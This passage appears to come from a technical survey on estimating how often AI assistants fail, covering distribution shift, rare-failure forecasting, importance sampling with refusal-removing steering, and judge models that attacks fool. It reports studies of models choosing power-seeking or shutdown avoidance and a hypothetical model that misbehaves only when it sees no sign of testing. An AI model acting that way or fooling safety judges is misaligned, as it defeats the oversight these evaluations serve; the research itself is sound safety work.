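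Outside knowledge can make one explanation more plausible. If the judge flags more responses because users in the new country ask more about codeine, and those questions are as risky as before, the developer should add codeine to the features and reweight. If users ask about the same things but the assistant fails more often because it misreads local brand names, the judge may detect failures as well as before. Or it may be worse at detecting them because it misreads the brand names too. In that case, neither calculation is right, and the true rate could be outside the range from 17.4% to 32.6%.

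### Predicting accuracy from confidence and agreement

Several methods estimate performance in a region without using any labels from it. The impossibility result implies that each must rely on some assumption about the shift, whether stated or not.

Garg and colleagues proposed a simple method called average thresholded confidence. A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible answer, and these probabilities provide a confidence score. On the labelled data, the evaluator picks a threshold $t$ so that the share of cases scoring below $t$ equals the classifier's error rate. The predicted error rate for the new region is the share of its cases that score below $t$.

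The medicines developer could use a judge's score, since a chatbot's reply doesn't come with a probability that it is safe. The developer would set the threshold so that 24 of the 400 labelled responses fell below it, matching the 24 failures. If 15% of responses in the new country fell below that threshold, the developer would predict a 15% failure rate there.

The 24 low-scoring responses do not have to be the 24 unsafe ones. The method only needs two kinds of mistake to balance, as the following identity makes clear:

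$$P(\text{unsafe}) - P(\text{score} < t) = P(\text{unsafe},\ \text{score} \ge t) - P(\text{safe},\ \text{score} < t)$$

On the labelled data, the evaluator chose $t$ to make this difference zero. In a new region it stays zero only if unsafe responses with high scores are still as common as safe responses with low scores. If the assistant gives wrong doses in Yoruba and the judge gives those responses high scores, unsafe responses with high scores will outnumber safe responses with low scores, and the prediction will be too low.

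Garg and colleagues tested the method in 2022, mainly on image classifiers and also on a small language model that classified product reviews and online comments. For each case, the table gives the method's average error in predicting accuracy, in percentage points, and the error of the best of four other methods.

| Test | Thresholded confidence | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 1.6 | 2.3 |
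| Toxic online comments | 7.1 | 10.8 |
| Newly collected or redrawn versions of ImageNet photographs | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 11.4 | 23.5 |
| Man-made and other non-living objects, new subgroups | 18.3 | 29.3 |

In the tests on new subgroups, a classifier might learn a broad category from some of its members and then be tested on others. Of all these tests, they are the most like an unlabelled region, and they gave the largest errors. The toxic comments are the closest in subject matter. An average error of 7.1 points would be larger than the medicines assistant's whole failure rate.

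Evaluators who have labels from earlier shifts can try to use them to learn a correction. Garg and colleagues tested this with one of the other methods, which predicts accuracy from the drop in the classifier's average confidence. They fitted the correction on familiar subgroups of living things and applied it to new ones. The correction reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but thresholded confidence had an average error of 10.2 points without any correction.

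A second approach compares many classifiers with each other. Earlier research had found that, for many pairs of old and new data sets, classifiers' accuracies on the two lie close to a straight line. This line can be used to predict a classifier's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old, but fitting it directly requires labels for both. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that, for neural networks, the line can be estimated without labels for the new data by using agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer. When accuracy followed a line, agreement followed almost the same line.

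In its simplest form, the method measures the agreement of many pairs of networks on both data sets and fits

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which makes the relationship straighter. The evaluator then uses the same $a$ and $b$ for accuracy. On a set of satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For a network with 90% accuracy on the old images, it predicts 86.5% on the new ones. The true accuracy line, with a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163, gives 85.5%.

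Baek and colleagues examined more than 20 data sets and hundreds of networks. Where agreement followed a line closely, the predictions had an average error of at most 2 percentage points. For images of cancer tissue, agreement did not follow a line ($R^2$ = 0.23), and neither did accuracy (0.26). An evaluator can therefore check the fit for agreement first and distrust the method if the fit is poor. Thresholded confidence lacks such a check. However, the pattern is empirical and not guaranteed, and the impossibility result still applies. The two lines also did not match closely for other types of classifier, such as random forests.

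Agreement-on-the-line is harder to use for chatbots than thresholded confidence, because two chatbots rarely give identical replies, even when both recommend the same dangerous dose. The developer could instead apply the method to a large collection of judges, since each verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe". This would estimate how often each judge is right in the new country, but not the chatbot's failure rate. If a judge is right 90% of the time and flags 30% of responses, the failure rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%.

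### From easy cases to hard ones

Sometimes a region has no labels because people cannot judge its cases reliably. A pharmacist can quickly check a standard dose of ibuprofen, but may be unsure about a patient who takes eight medicines and has failing kidneys. The evaluator then has labels only for easy cases, and reweighting them cannot produce labels for hard ones. Researchers hope that a model trained on the easy labels will learn to recognise a property, such as whether a statement is true, that also applies to the hard cases. They call this easy-to-hard generalisation.

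Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this kind of extension on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe, which calculates a score from a language model's internal numbers as the model reads a statement. The training data were labelled statements that one number is larger than another, and they then applied the probe to harder tasks whose labels it had not seen. They compared it with methods that use no labels, such as finding the direction in which the model's internal numbers differ most between "yes" and "no" answers to the same question.

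The task closest to a safety evaluation was to separate malicious sequences of computer commands from harmless ones. Given one of each, the probe trained on easy statements ranked them correctly 87% of the time with the larger model and 67% with the smaller one, where guessing would give 50%. The methods that trained on unlabelled commands never exceeded 75% when at least 99% of those commands were harmless, as is usual in safety work.

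Other tasks showed how a probe can learn the wrong feature. When Canavan and colleagues added a remark that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in a solution had much less effect. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. A probe can apparently learn any feature that the model represents strongly instead of the one the evaluator wants. For example, a probe for unsafe medical advice might respond to an anxious tone.

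The methods also gave confident scores to statements that have no right answer. On a mixture of mathematics solutions and political opinions, a good method should have given confident scores to the mathematics and uncertain scores to the opinions, but every method tested gave roughly equally confident scores to both. Training a probe on the easy labels and the unlabelled hard cases together helped only sometimes.

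These experiments did not test methods that retrain the whole model, which might do better. Still, they give reason not to trust a good result on an easy task, since the same approach gave 87% with one model and 67% with another. Canavan and colleagues could measure the difference because they had kept the correct labels for the hard tasks. An evaluator without those labels would see plausible scores from both models. Even the 87% measures only how well the probe ranks cases. Turning its scores into a failure rate would require a threshold, and one set on statements about numbers may be meaningless for computer commands.

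### What a few labels in the new region would settle

A few labels can rule out a badly wrong prediction. Suppose thresholded confidence predicts a failure rate of 5% in the new country, and a local pharmacist labels ten randomly drawn responses and finds four unsafe. If the true rate were 5%, four or more failures would happen only about one time in a thousand. Ten labels are too few to measure the new rate precisely, but the developer would know not to rely on the prediction.

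Labels can also distinguish between the two explanations for the judge's flags. The explanations differ most clearly on flagged responses, of which 56% are unsafe under the first and 90% under the second. If the pharmacist labels 20 flagged responses chosen at random, about 11 should be unsafe under the first explanation and about 18 under the second. The developer could decide in advance to accept the second explanation if at least 16 are unsafe. This rule would be wrong about 2% of the time if the first explanation were true, and about 4% of the time if the second were.

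Both explanations may be false, so it is better to use the labels to estimate the rate directly. The developer could label 20 flagged and 20 unflagged responses, then weight the two results by 30% and 70%. If either explanation is right, the standard error would be between 3.7 and 4.6 points, about the same as for 100 labels drawn at random from the whole region. The developer would not have to assume anything about how the new country resembles the old one, as long as the responses are drawn at random within each group and people keep asking similar questions. The last condition would not hold if someone chose inputs to make the assistant fail.

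Even if all 20 labelled unflagged responses were safe, up to 14% of unflagged responses could still be unsafe, which would add almost 10 points to the overall failure rate. The developer should therefore use most of any further labels on unflagged responses. For Yoruba, the failure rate could be as high as 45% even if all five conversations were judged safe.

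## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the tests

Suppose the medicines assistant recommends a lethal dose once in 10 million conversations. The input might be rare, so that one question in 10 million, perhaps about an unusual pair of medicines, leads to a lethal dose nearly every time. Repeating ordinary questions will never reveal this problem. Alternatively, the response might be rare, so that the assistant gives a lethal dose in one random reply out of 10 million, whatever the question. An evaluator can then find the failure with any question by drawing enough replies. Many real failures are probably somewhere in between, because some questions are riskier than others.

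Random sampling can find both kinds, but it takes far too many conversations. At a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, a million independent conversations have only a 9.5% chance of containing a failure. By the rule of three, a 95% chance takes about 30 million. Measuring the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 failures, or a billion conversations. Replaying recorded traffic has the same limitation, which is why OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything rarer than once in 200,000 messages.

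### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a question's chance of producing a failure its elicitation probability. It can distinguish between two questions that have both received only safe replies. A question with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure is much more worrying than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

Evaluators can estimate this probability by generating many replies to the same question. Finding the probability of one exact reply takes less computation, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Evaluators can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in that reply without generating it.

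The forecast uses only the riskiest questions in the test. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one question in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and assume that for high scores the share $S(\psi)$ of questions above a given score follows

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

where $a$ is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S = 1/n$ and converting back to probabilities gives

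$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}, \qquad k = -1/a, \quad c = e^{b/a}$$

Suppose the medicines developer tests 1,000 questions. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent therefore falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as $n$ grows from 100 to 1,000. Under the formula's assumption, it falls by another third each time $n$ grows tenfold, to 2.67 at $n = 10{,}000$ and 1.78 at $n = 100{,}000$. The riskiest question in 100,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%.

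This forecast is sensitive to the few values it is based on. If the figure for one question in 1,000 were $10^{-4.5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, about a third as large, the forecast would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. A straight line is right for one of them, the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues chose this type partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training. The choice is plausible, but they had to test it by experiment.

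### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each chemical or topic, a version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 questions intended to elicit the information. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the results for 10,000 or more, and compared the forecasts with the actual results. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the models Anthropic had trained them from.

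They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The model answered multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 system prompts, and they forecast how many of the prompts would lead it to choose the misaligned answer.

As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table shows the factor by which the forecasts were typically wrong, converted from average errors on a logarithmic scale.

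| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a fixed harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Share of questions likely to elicit a harmful keyword (1,000 tested) | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance that at least one reply is the harmful sentence (1,000 tested) | 19 | 330 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The line is clearly the better method, but an error factor of 47 is large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The line's errors were mostly on the cautious side. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

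The third row of the table concerns a risk that can be high even when no single question is dangerous. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%.

A model can word harmful information in many ways, so a fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for it. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 replies to each question from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a keyword appearing were off by 17 percentage points on average. They were right three times out of four about whether it would exceed 50%.

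The largest forecasts covered somewhat less than 1,000 times as many questions as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of questions, which they regard as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 questions to a billion is a millionfold increase, and none of their experiments came close to that. They also drew the test and deployment questions from the same source, so the results do not show how accurate the forecasts would be if users changed what they asked.

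### Importance sampling on small models

Instead of extrapolating from near misses, an evaluator can sample from a distribution in which failures are common and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling, and it uses the same principle as the weights for labels chosen with unequal probabilities. If $p(x)$ is the probability of case $x$ in the distribution of interest, $q(x)$ is its probability in the one the evaluator samples from, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

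$$P(\text{failure}) = E_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous reply to a certain question once in 100,000 times, and an altered version does so once in ten. Among 1,000 replies from the altered version, about 100 will be dangerous. The original is on average 10,000 times less likely to produce these replies, so each counts as about 0.0001 of a failure. The total is about 0.01 failures in 1,000 replies, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the original's true failure rate.

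In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave three very small language models random strings of tokens, such as English words or fragments of computer code, and used different methods to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for what came next. The models always chose their most likely token, so only the input was random. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

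One of their two importance sampling methods works out how much each input token tends to raise the target token's score and draws the helpful tokens more often. The other changes an input one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with high scores, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. Both were much more accurate than random sampling. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, which Wu and Hilton think depend more on interactions between tokens.

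Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator facing a real rare failure would have no such probabilities and would have to rely on unadjusted estimates, which could be considerably worse.

Importance sampling also requires finding inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the function as random.

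Another method does not need a failing input. It records the model's activations just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This method was more accurate than random sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. It also assumes that the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated does not guarantee.

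### Steering a model towards harmful replies

In 2026, Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the other kind of rare event, an unlikely reply to a fixed question. Their repeated sampling, described in the first section, needed 10,000 replies to each harmful request. To use fewer, they sampled from a deliberately less safe version of each model.

Angell and colleagues made this version by steering, which means changing a model's internal numbers while it writes. The difference between the model's average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction makes the model refuse less often. If the steered model is too different from the original, a few replies get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. They therefore blended the two models' token probabilities, or switched to the original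 model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings with an automated search on 10% of the requests.

For most requests, 1,000 replies from the steered model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. In tests of sycophancy and invented facts, which used ordinary questions and different steering directions, the method needed about 5% as many replies as direct sampling. Overall, Angell and colleagues report that it reduces the number of replies needed by a factor of 10 to 20.

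The comparison on harmful requests left out any request that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 direct samples. It therefore can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000, which include some of the published ones. For a question about making people feel inferior because of their gender, the method put Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply at 5 in a trillion, which direct sampling can't easily check. One of 25 rewordings raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000, which is high enough to check easily that way.

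Large differences between rewordings mean that the estimate for one question says little about how the model will behave with real users. Angell and colleagues therefore also made forecasts for unseen questions. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of questions with a failure probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new questions exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

They estimated $F$ from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the other 70% well. This was an easy test, because they divided the rewordings at random. Nearly every request in the 70% would have had other versions of itself in the 30%.

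For the medicines assistant, removing the refusal direction might achieve very little, because the assistant already answers when a parent asks how much paracetamol to give. The danger is a wrong dose. The developer would need to collect examples of wrong doses and find a direction that makes such mistakes more common. If the steered model rarely makes the mistake that matters, the sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

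### Reaching a rare failure in stages

When failures differ in severity, an evaluator can estimate how likely the worst ones are by working up through a series of milder ones. Engineers developed this technique, called subset simulation, to estimate the chance that a structure will fail.

The medicines developer could score each reply by how far the recommended dose exceeds the limit. It would start with 1,000 random questions and set the first threshold at the score that the worst 10% of replies reach. It would keep the 100 questions that produced those replies, make small random changes to them, and accept a changed question only if the new reply still reached the threshold. The rule for accepting changes must also preserve how common the questions are relative to one another. This produces 1,000 new questions that represent the worst 10%, and the score that the worst tenth of their replies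 reach becomes the next threshold.

If the fifth threshold is a lethal dose, and 10% of the questions pass each stage, the estimated probability of a lethal dose is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

This takes 1,000 replies for the first stage and 900 for each of the other four, or 4,600 in total. Random sampling would need about 300,000 replies for a 95% chance of finding at least one lethal dose.

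*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses this technique in a system called RareTrap. RareTrap represents each prompt as 200 random numbers so that it can make small changes to the prompt. A fixed formula converts these numbers into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of another language model, the surrogate. The prompts need not form sentences. The formula and the random numbers define exactly how likely each prompt is, so the failure probability is precisely defined, but it does not measure how often failures would occur for real users.

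The study tested ten open models for two behaviours that waste computing power, writing at least 20,000 tokens and repeating the same phrases almost endlessly. It tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for length. With the same surrogate for all ten open models, the chance of an overlong reply ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The chance was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Sonnet 4.6 at its higher reasoning setting, but Sonnet's figure is low partly because its provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts.

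Changing the surrogate changed the results for some models by a factor of more than 50. Nemotron Nano 9B wrote overlong replies to 54.5% of the prompts when it was its own surrogate, but to only 0.93% when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. Prompt length can also matter. When Qwen3-14B was its own surrogate, lengthening the prompts from 40 to 80 tokens raised the estimated chance of extreme repetition from 0.04% to 1.2%. Comparisons between models therefore only make sense with identical settings.

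Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against random sampling in four cases, two for each behaviour. In every case, the average estimate from five runs was within the 95% interval from random sampling. They do not claim that this establishes RareTrap's accuracy for much rarer events. In one setting, the threshold got stuck because many replies had the same score, and RareTrap had produced no usable estimate after 5,500 replies.

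The method also needs a series of increasingly severe replies leading up to the failure. A reply's length can grow gradually, but if the assistant gives a lethal dose because it misplaces a decimal point, questions that lead to slightly high doses may be no closer to triggering that mistake than other questions.

### What each method needs

The costs in the table are those of the published experiments, and they are not for equally rare events.

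| Method | Access to the model | Model runs | How it identifies failures | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Replies | About 3 divided by the failure rate, to see one failure | Any judge | Any the evaluator can sample |
| Forecast from the riskiest questions | Token probabilities, or many replies per question | 100 to 1,000 questions | Fixed sentence, keyword or chosen answer | Test and future questions from the same source |
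| Importance sampling on inputs | Full internals | 65,536 | One exact token | Random strings with independent tokens |
| Importance sampling on replies | Full internals | 500 to 1,000 per question, plus tuning | A judge model | Replies to a fixed question |
| Staged thresholds | Replies | 200 to 3,700 | A numerical severity score | Prompts built from a surrogate model |

An outside evaluator without access to a model's internals could use staged thresholds, or draw many replies to each question and extrapolate. Only the forecast from the riskiest questions is meant to directly estimate a failure rate in future use, but it also has the largest known errors. The developer of an open model could use steered models to measure the elicitation probabilities the forecast depends on, a combination of methods that Angell and colleagues suggest.

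### When false alarms outnumber failures

All these methods need something to decide whether a reply is a failure, and for most harms that will be a judge model. Suppose a judge catches every lethal dose and wrongly flags only 1 safe reply in 10,000, which would be excellent by the standards of the earlier sections. If lethal doses occur once in 10 million replies, the judge will flag about 1,000 safe replies for every lethal one, so the flag rate will be about 1,000 times the failure rate.

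Subtracting the false-positive rate does not solve this, because the evaluator would have to know that rate to within less than 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, even showing that a judge's false-positive rate is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million safe replies with no false flags. Having people read everything the judge flags is more practical. The pharmacists could read 1,001 replies, but with the judge from the running example, which flags 4.3% of safe replies, they would have to read more than 400,000. Reading the flagged replies would also not find lethal doses that the judge missed.

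Importance sampling can make a false alarm distort the estimate much more. In the earlier example, each truly dangerous reply counted as about 0.0001 of a failure. A safe reply that both versions of the assistant are about equally likely to write has a weight close to 1. If the judge wrongly flags one such reply, that reply adds as much to the estimate as 10,000 dangerous ones, making the estimate about 100 times too high. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, this would happen in about 9% of samples of 1,000 replies.

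The other methods can also select for the judge's mistakes. If a forecast uses the ten highest elicitation probabilities, all ten may come from questions whose safe answers the judge marks as unsafe. Staged thresholds keep the highest-scoring replies, including any that the judge wrongly scores as severe. RareTrap's published tests avoid the problem by counting tokens and repeated phrases, which a program can do exactly.

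### Failures with a cause that the sample lacks

Suppose one question in a million mentions an uncommon brand of medicine that the assistant confuses with another, and the assistant nearly always answers by recommending a lethal dose. A test of 1,000 questions has a 0.1% chance of including such a question. Otherwise, the test results, and any forecast based on them, would be the same as if the problem did not exist. The earlier forecast would put the chance of a lethal recommendation on the riskiest question in a million at about 6.5%, when it is actually close to 100%.

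Larger samples of similar questions would make that forecast more precise but not more accurate. The straight line describes how risk grows among the kinds of failure already in the sample, and a failure with a different cause may not lie on it. Importance sampling and staged thresholds might find the brand if their search happens to lead there. If they miss it, their estimates leave it out, and the calculated uncertainty doesn't reflect the omission.

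Wu and Hilton consider a harder case, in which a model looks for signs that it is being tested and behaves badly only when it finds none. They suggest building an input distribution that gives every possible real input at least a tiny probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic output. This distribution would include the dangerous inputs, but a sample from it could easily contain none. This is one reason they want methods that work from a model's internals without first finding a failing input. So far they have tested such methods only on single-token outputs of very small models.

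For the medicines assistant, the developer could look for causes of failure directly, for example by testing each brand name on a list. A single question about the brand the assistant gets wrong would probably reveal the failure, and someone who wanted the assistant to fail could find that question the same way.

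## When an adversary chooses the inputs

The 6% failure rate the pharmacists found applies to users who ask the same kinds of questions as before, in about the same proportions. Someone who wants the medicines assistant to fail can try many questions and keep sending the ones that make it fail. Someone else may try to distort the evaluation, for example by filling the traffic with easy questions so that the assistant looks safer. Both are forms of adversarial selection, which makes the labelled cases a less reliable guide to the unlabelled ones.

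### From 6% to almost 100%

Suppose attackers send so many questions about children's doses (region A) that these make up 90% of traffic. Two of the four labelled answers in region A were unsafe, compared with 5.6% elsewhere. If the region's true rate is 50%, the overall rate becomes

$$0.90 \times 50\% + 0.10 \times 5.6\% = 45.6\%$$

If an attacker instead finds one question that reliably gets a dangerous answer and sends it over and over, the failure rate approaches 100%. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about classifiers. An adversary who finds a single mistake can repeat it, however accurate the classifier is.

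Reweighting by region can correct for the excess of questions about children's doses only if the region has enough labels. With four labels, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 84%. With 100 labels from region A, the standard error would be about 4.5 points.

More labels from ordinary traffic do not help if the attackers select on a feature that nobody recorded. Suppose half the parents in region A leave out the child's weight, and the assistant gives unsafe answers to all of them and safe answers to the rest. The region's failure rate on ordinary traffic is 50%. If the attackers always leave out the weight, the overall failure rate is 90.6%, but reweighting by region still gives an estimate of 45.6%. Another thousand ordinary labels would only make this wrong estimate more precise. The developer could start recording whether each question includes a weight. But attackers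 can find questions that work without knowing why they work, so they may be selecting on a feature that the developer has never considered.

This example violates the covariate shift assumption, because the chance of failure in region A rises from 50% to 100%. Overlap fails if the attackers write questions that no ordinary user would ask, since such questions had no chance of being labelled. Label shift could still hold if the attackers repeated a random sample of all the assistant's failures, in which case the judge would still catch about 83% of them. But if they repeat a single failure, the judge will probably either catch it nearly every time or miss it nearly every time. If the judge misses it, the flag rate will be close to zero even though nearly every response is unsafe.

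### Two worst-case bounds

An evaluator who doesn't know how the inputs were selected can still ask how high the failure rate could be. One bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. The other uses the density ratio, which is how many times more common an input is in the new distribution than in the old. If $P$ is the ordinary distribution, $Q$ the new one, and $\theta_P$ and $\theta_Q$ the failure rates, then

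$$\theta_Q \le \theta_P + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_Q \le \theta_P \times \max_x \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

When the input distribution changes, the probability that the assistant fails can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. It also can't grow by a larger factor than the largest ratio of the new density to the old. Goldwasser and colleagues prove these bounds for the inputs that a classifier declines to judge. Applying them to failures is an inference, but the same argument works for any fixed set of inputs.

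| Change in the inputs | Actual failure rate | Ordinary rate plus distance | Ordinary rate times largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A grows from 1% to 2% | 6.4% | 7% | 12% |
| Region A grows from 1% to 20% | 14.4% | 25% | 120% |
| Region A grows from 1% to 90% | 45.6% | 95% | 540% |
| One failing question grows from 1 in a million to all traffic | About 100% | 106% | 6,000,000% |

A bound above 100% rules nothing out. For the 90% case, the distance bound of 95% is nearly useless too, but it can't be much lower if the evaluator knows only that the overall ordinary rate is 6%. Every answer in region A could then be unsafe, which would make the new rate about 90.5%. The evaluator can lower this worst-case rate only with labels from region A.

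The distance bound can also be much too high. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a classifier trained on 100 equally common species of mushroom and then used on nine of those species and one new one. If the classifier abstains only on the new species, it abstains 10% of the time, but the distance between the two distributions is 91%.

The ratio bound is more useful for very rare failures. If the assistant recommends a lethal dose in one ordinary conversation in 10 million, and no input becomes more than 90 times as common, the new rate is at most 9 in a million. The distance bound on that rate would still be about 89%.

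Both bounds depend on the full distributions of inputs, and comparing only recorded features can badly underestimate the difference between them. Suppose the attackers keep every region's share of traffic the same but send only questions that cause failures. The distance measured by region is zero and the largest ratio is 1, so an evaluator would conclude that the failure rate is at most 6% when it is close to 100%. Measuring the distance between distributions of whole conversations is not practical either. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that with too few samples, an evaluator cannot tell two identical distributions from two that have no inputs in common. The number of samples needed grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. It would be around a million for a trillion possible questions, and there are vastly more than a trillion possible conversations.

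### A judge tested only on ordinary responses

The error-rate correction looks well suited to attacks because it allows the share of failures to change. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with enough labelled cases, the correction remains unbiased after such a change as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

Attacks can easily violate that condition. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to the responses, such as to their style, could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful responses that a judge missed on the same dataset. When they altered the responses specifically to fool the judges, some judges classified every harmful response as safe.

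If the share of unsafe responses that the medicines developer's judge caught were 24 percentage points lower under attack than in ordinary use, and the true failure rate were 45.6%, the error-rate correction would give an estimate of 32%. If the judge missed every unsafe response, the estimate would be negative.

Attacks can also produce many false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit of judges published in March 2026, used 100 harmful requests, four open models and five ways of submitting the requests, including asking directly. An automated judge flagged responses as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of these. They agreed that 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper gives this share as 78%, but its counts show that it swapped the 22% and 78% figures.) The labellers counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked, so a stricter standard would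 have left fewer real successes.

The study then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Most did little better than guessing. For one judge, the chance of ranking a harmful response above a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64% across the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the judge's threshold could not fix this. Using several judges did not help much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes, and for some kinds of request they were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

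These results overstate how bad judges are in general. The researchers tested the judges only on responses that another judge had already flagged, so they left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. For the same reason, the study provides little information about how many harmful responses judges miss.

False alarms matter especially when an attacker makes many attempts, because evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any response. If the medicines assistant gave 100 safe answers and the judge had an independent 4.3% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 99%. In one of the study's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

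Larger tests suggest that a judge's errors can be worst where failures are most common. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 538 risky Chinese questions and statements, and on 8,877 versions altered in 21 ways to get past the models' safety training. Depending on the model, 0.93% to 3.35% of responses to the original versions were unsafe, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% for the altered ones. The two most effective alterations produced unsafe responses 91% and 70% of the time, and all seven judges in the study were worse at detecting unsafe responses to these two.

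Models supplied most of the reference verdicts, and experts checked only a sample, so part of this pattern could come from errors in those verdicts. The pattern is still a good reason not to apply one set of error rates to all attacks. To correct for a judge's errors under attack, an evaluator needs human labels on responses to the same kinds of attack.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a mathematical guarantee for judges, but it does not protect against an adversary who looks for the most damaging way to alter a response. They measure how much a judge's scores change when they alter the formatting or other irrelevant features of a response, then add random noise to the scores. With high probability, a random alteration of the same kind will not change the resulting scores by more than a chosen amount. This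 guarantee applies to one fixed set of cases and to alterations whose effects are no larger than those tested. Feuer and colleagues chose an average-case guarantee because they considered worst-case analysis too conservative.

### Failures that somebody reported

Developers often get labelled failures from user reports. Suppose users report 10% of the assistant's unsafe answers and 0.1% of its safe ones. The pool of 100,000 conversations contains about 6,000 unsafe answers, so the developer would receive about 600 correct reports and 94 mistaken ones. About 86% of the reported answers would be unsafe, compared with 6% of the whole pool.

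An adversary can change this figure without changing the assistant. If someone submitted 1,000 false reports, the share of reported answers that were unsafe would fall from 86% to 35%. Someone who tricks the assistant into giving dangerous information also has no reason to report it, so such answers have almost no chance of being labelled, and no weighting of the reported cases can represent them.

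There seems to be little direct evidence on how reporting distorts estimates of chatbot failures. The closest work is the hospital study by Ulichney and Coston, who warn that missing outcomes can create a false appearance of change in the relationship between features and outcomes. Their correction assumes that recorded features explain which outcomes are missing, and attackers who hide their successes would violate that assumption. User reports are still a good source of cases to investigate.

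### Unlabelled pools that attackers can add to

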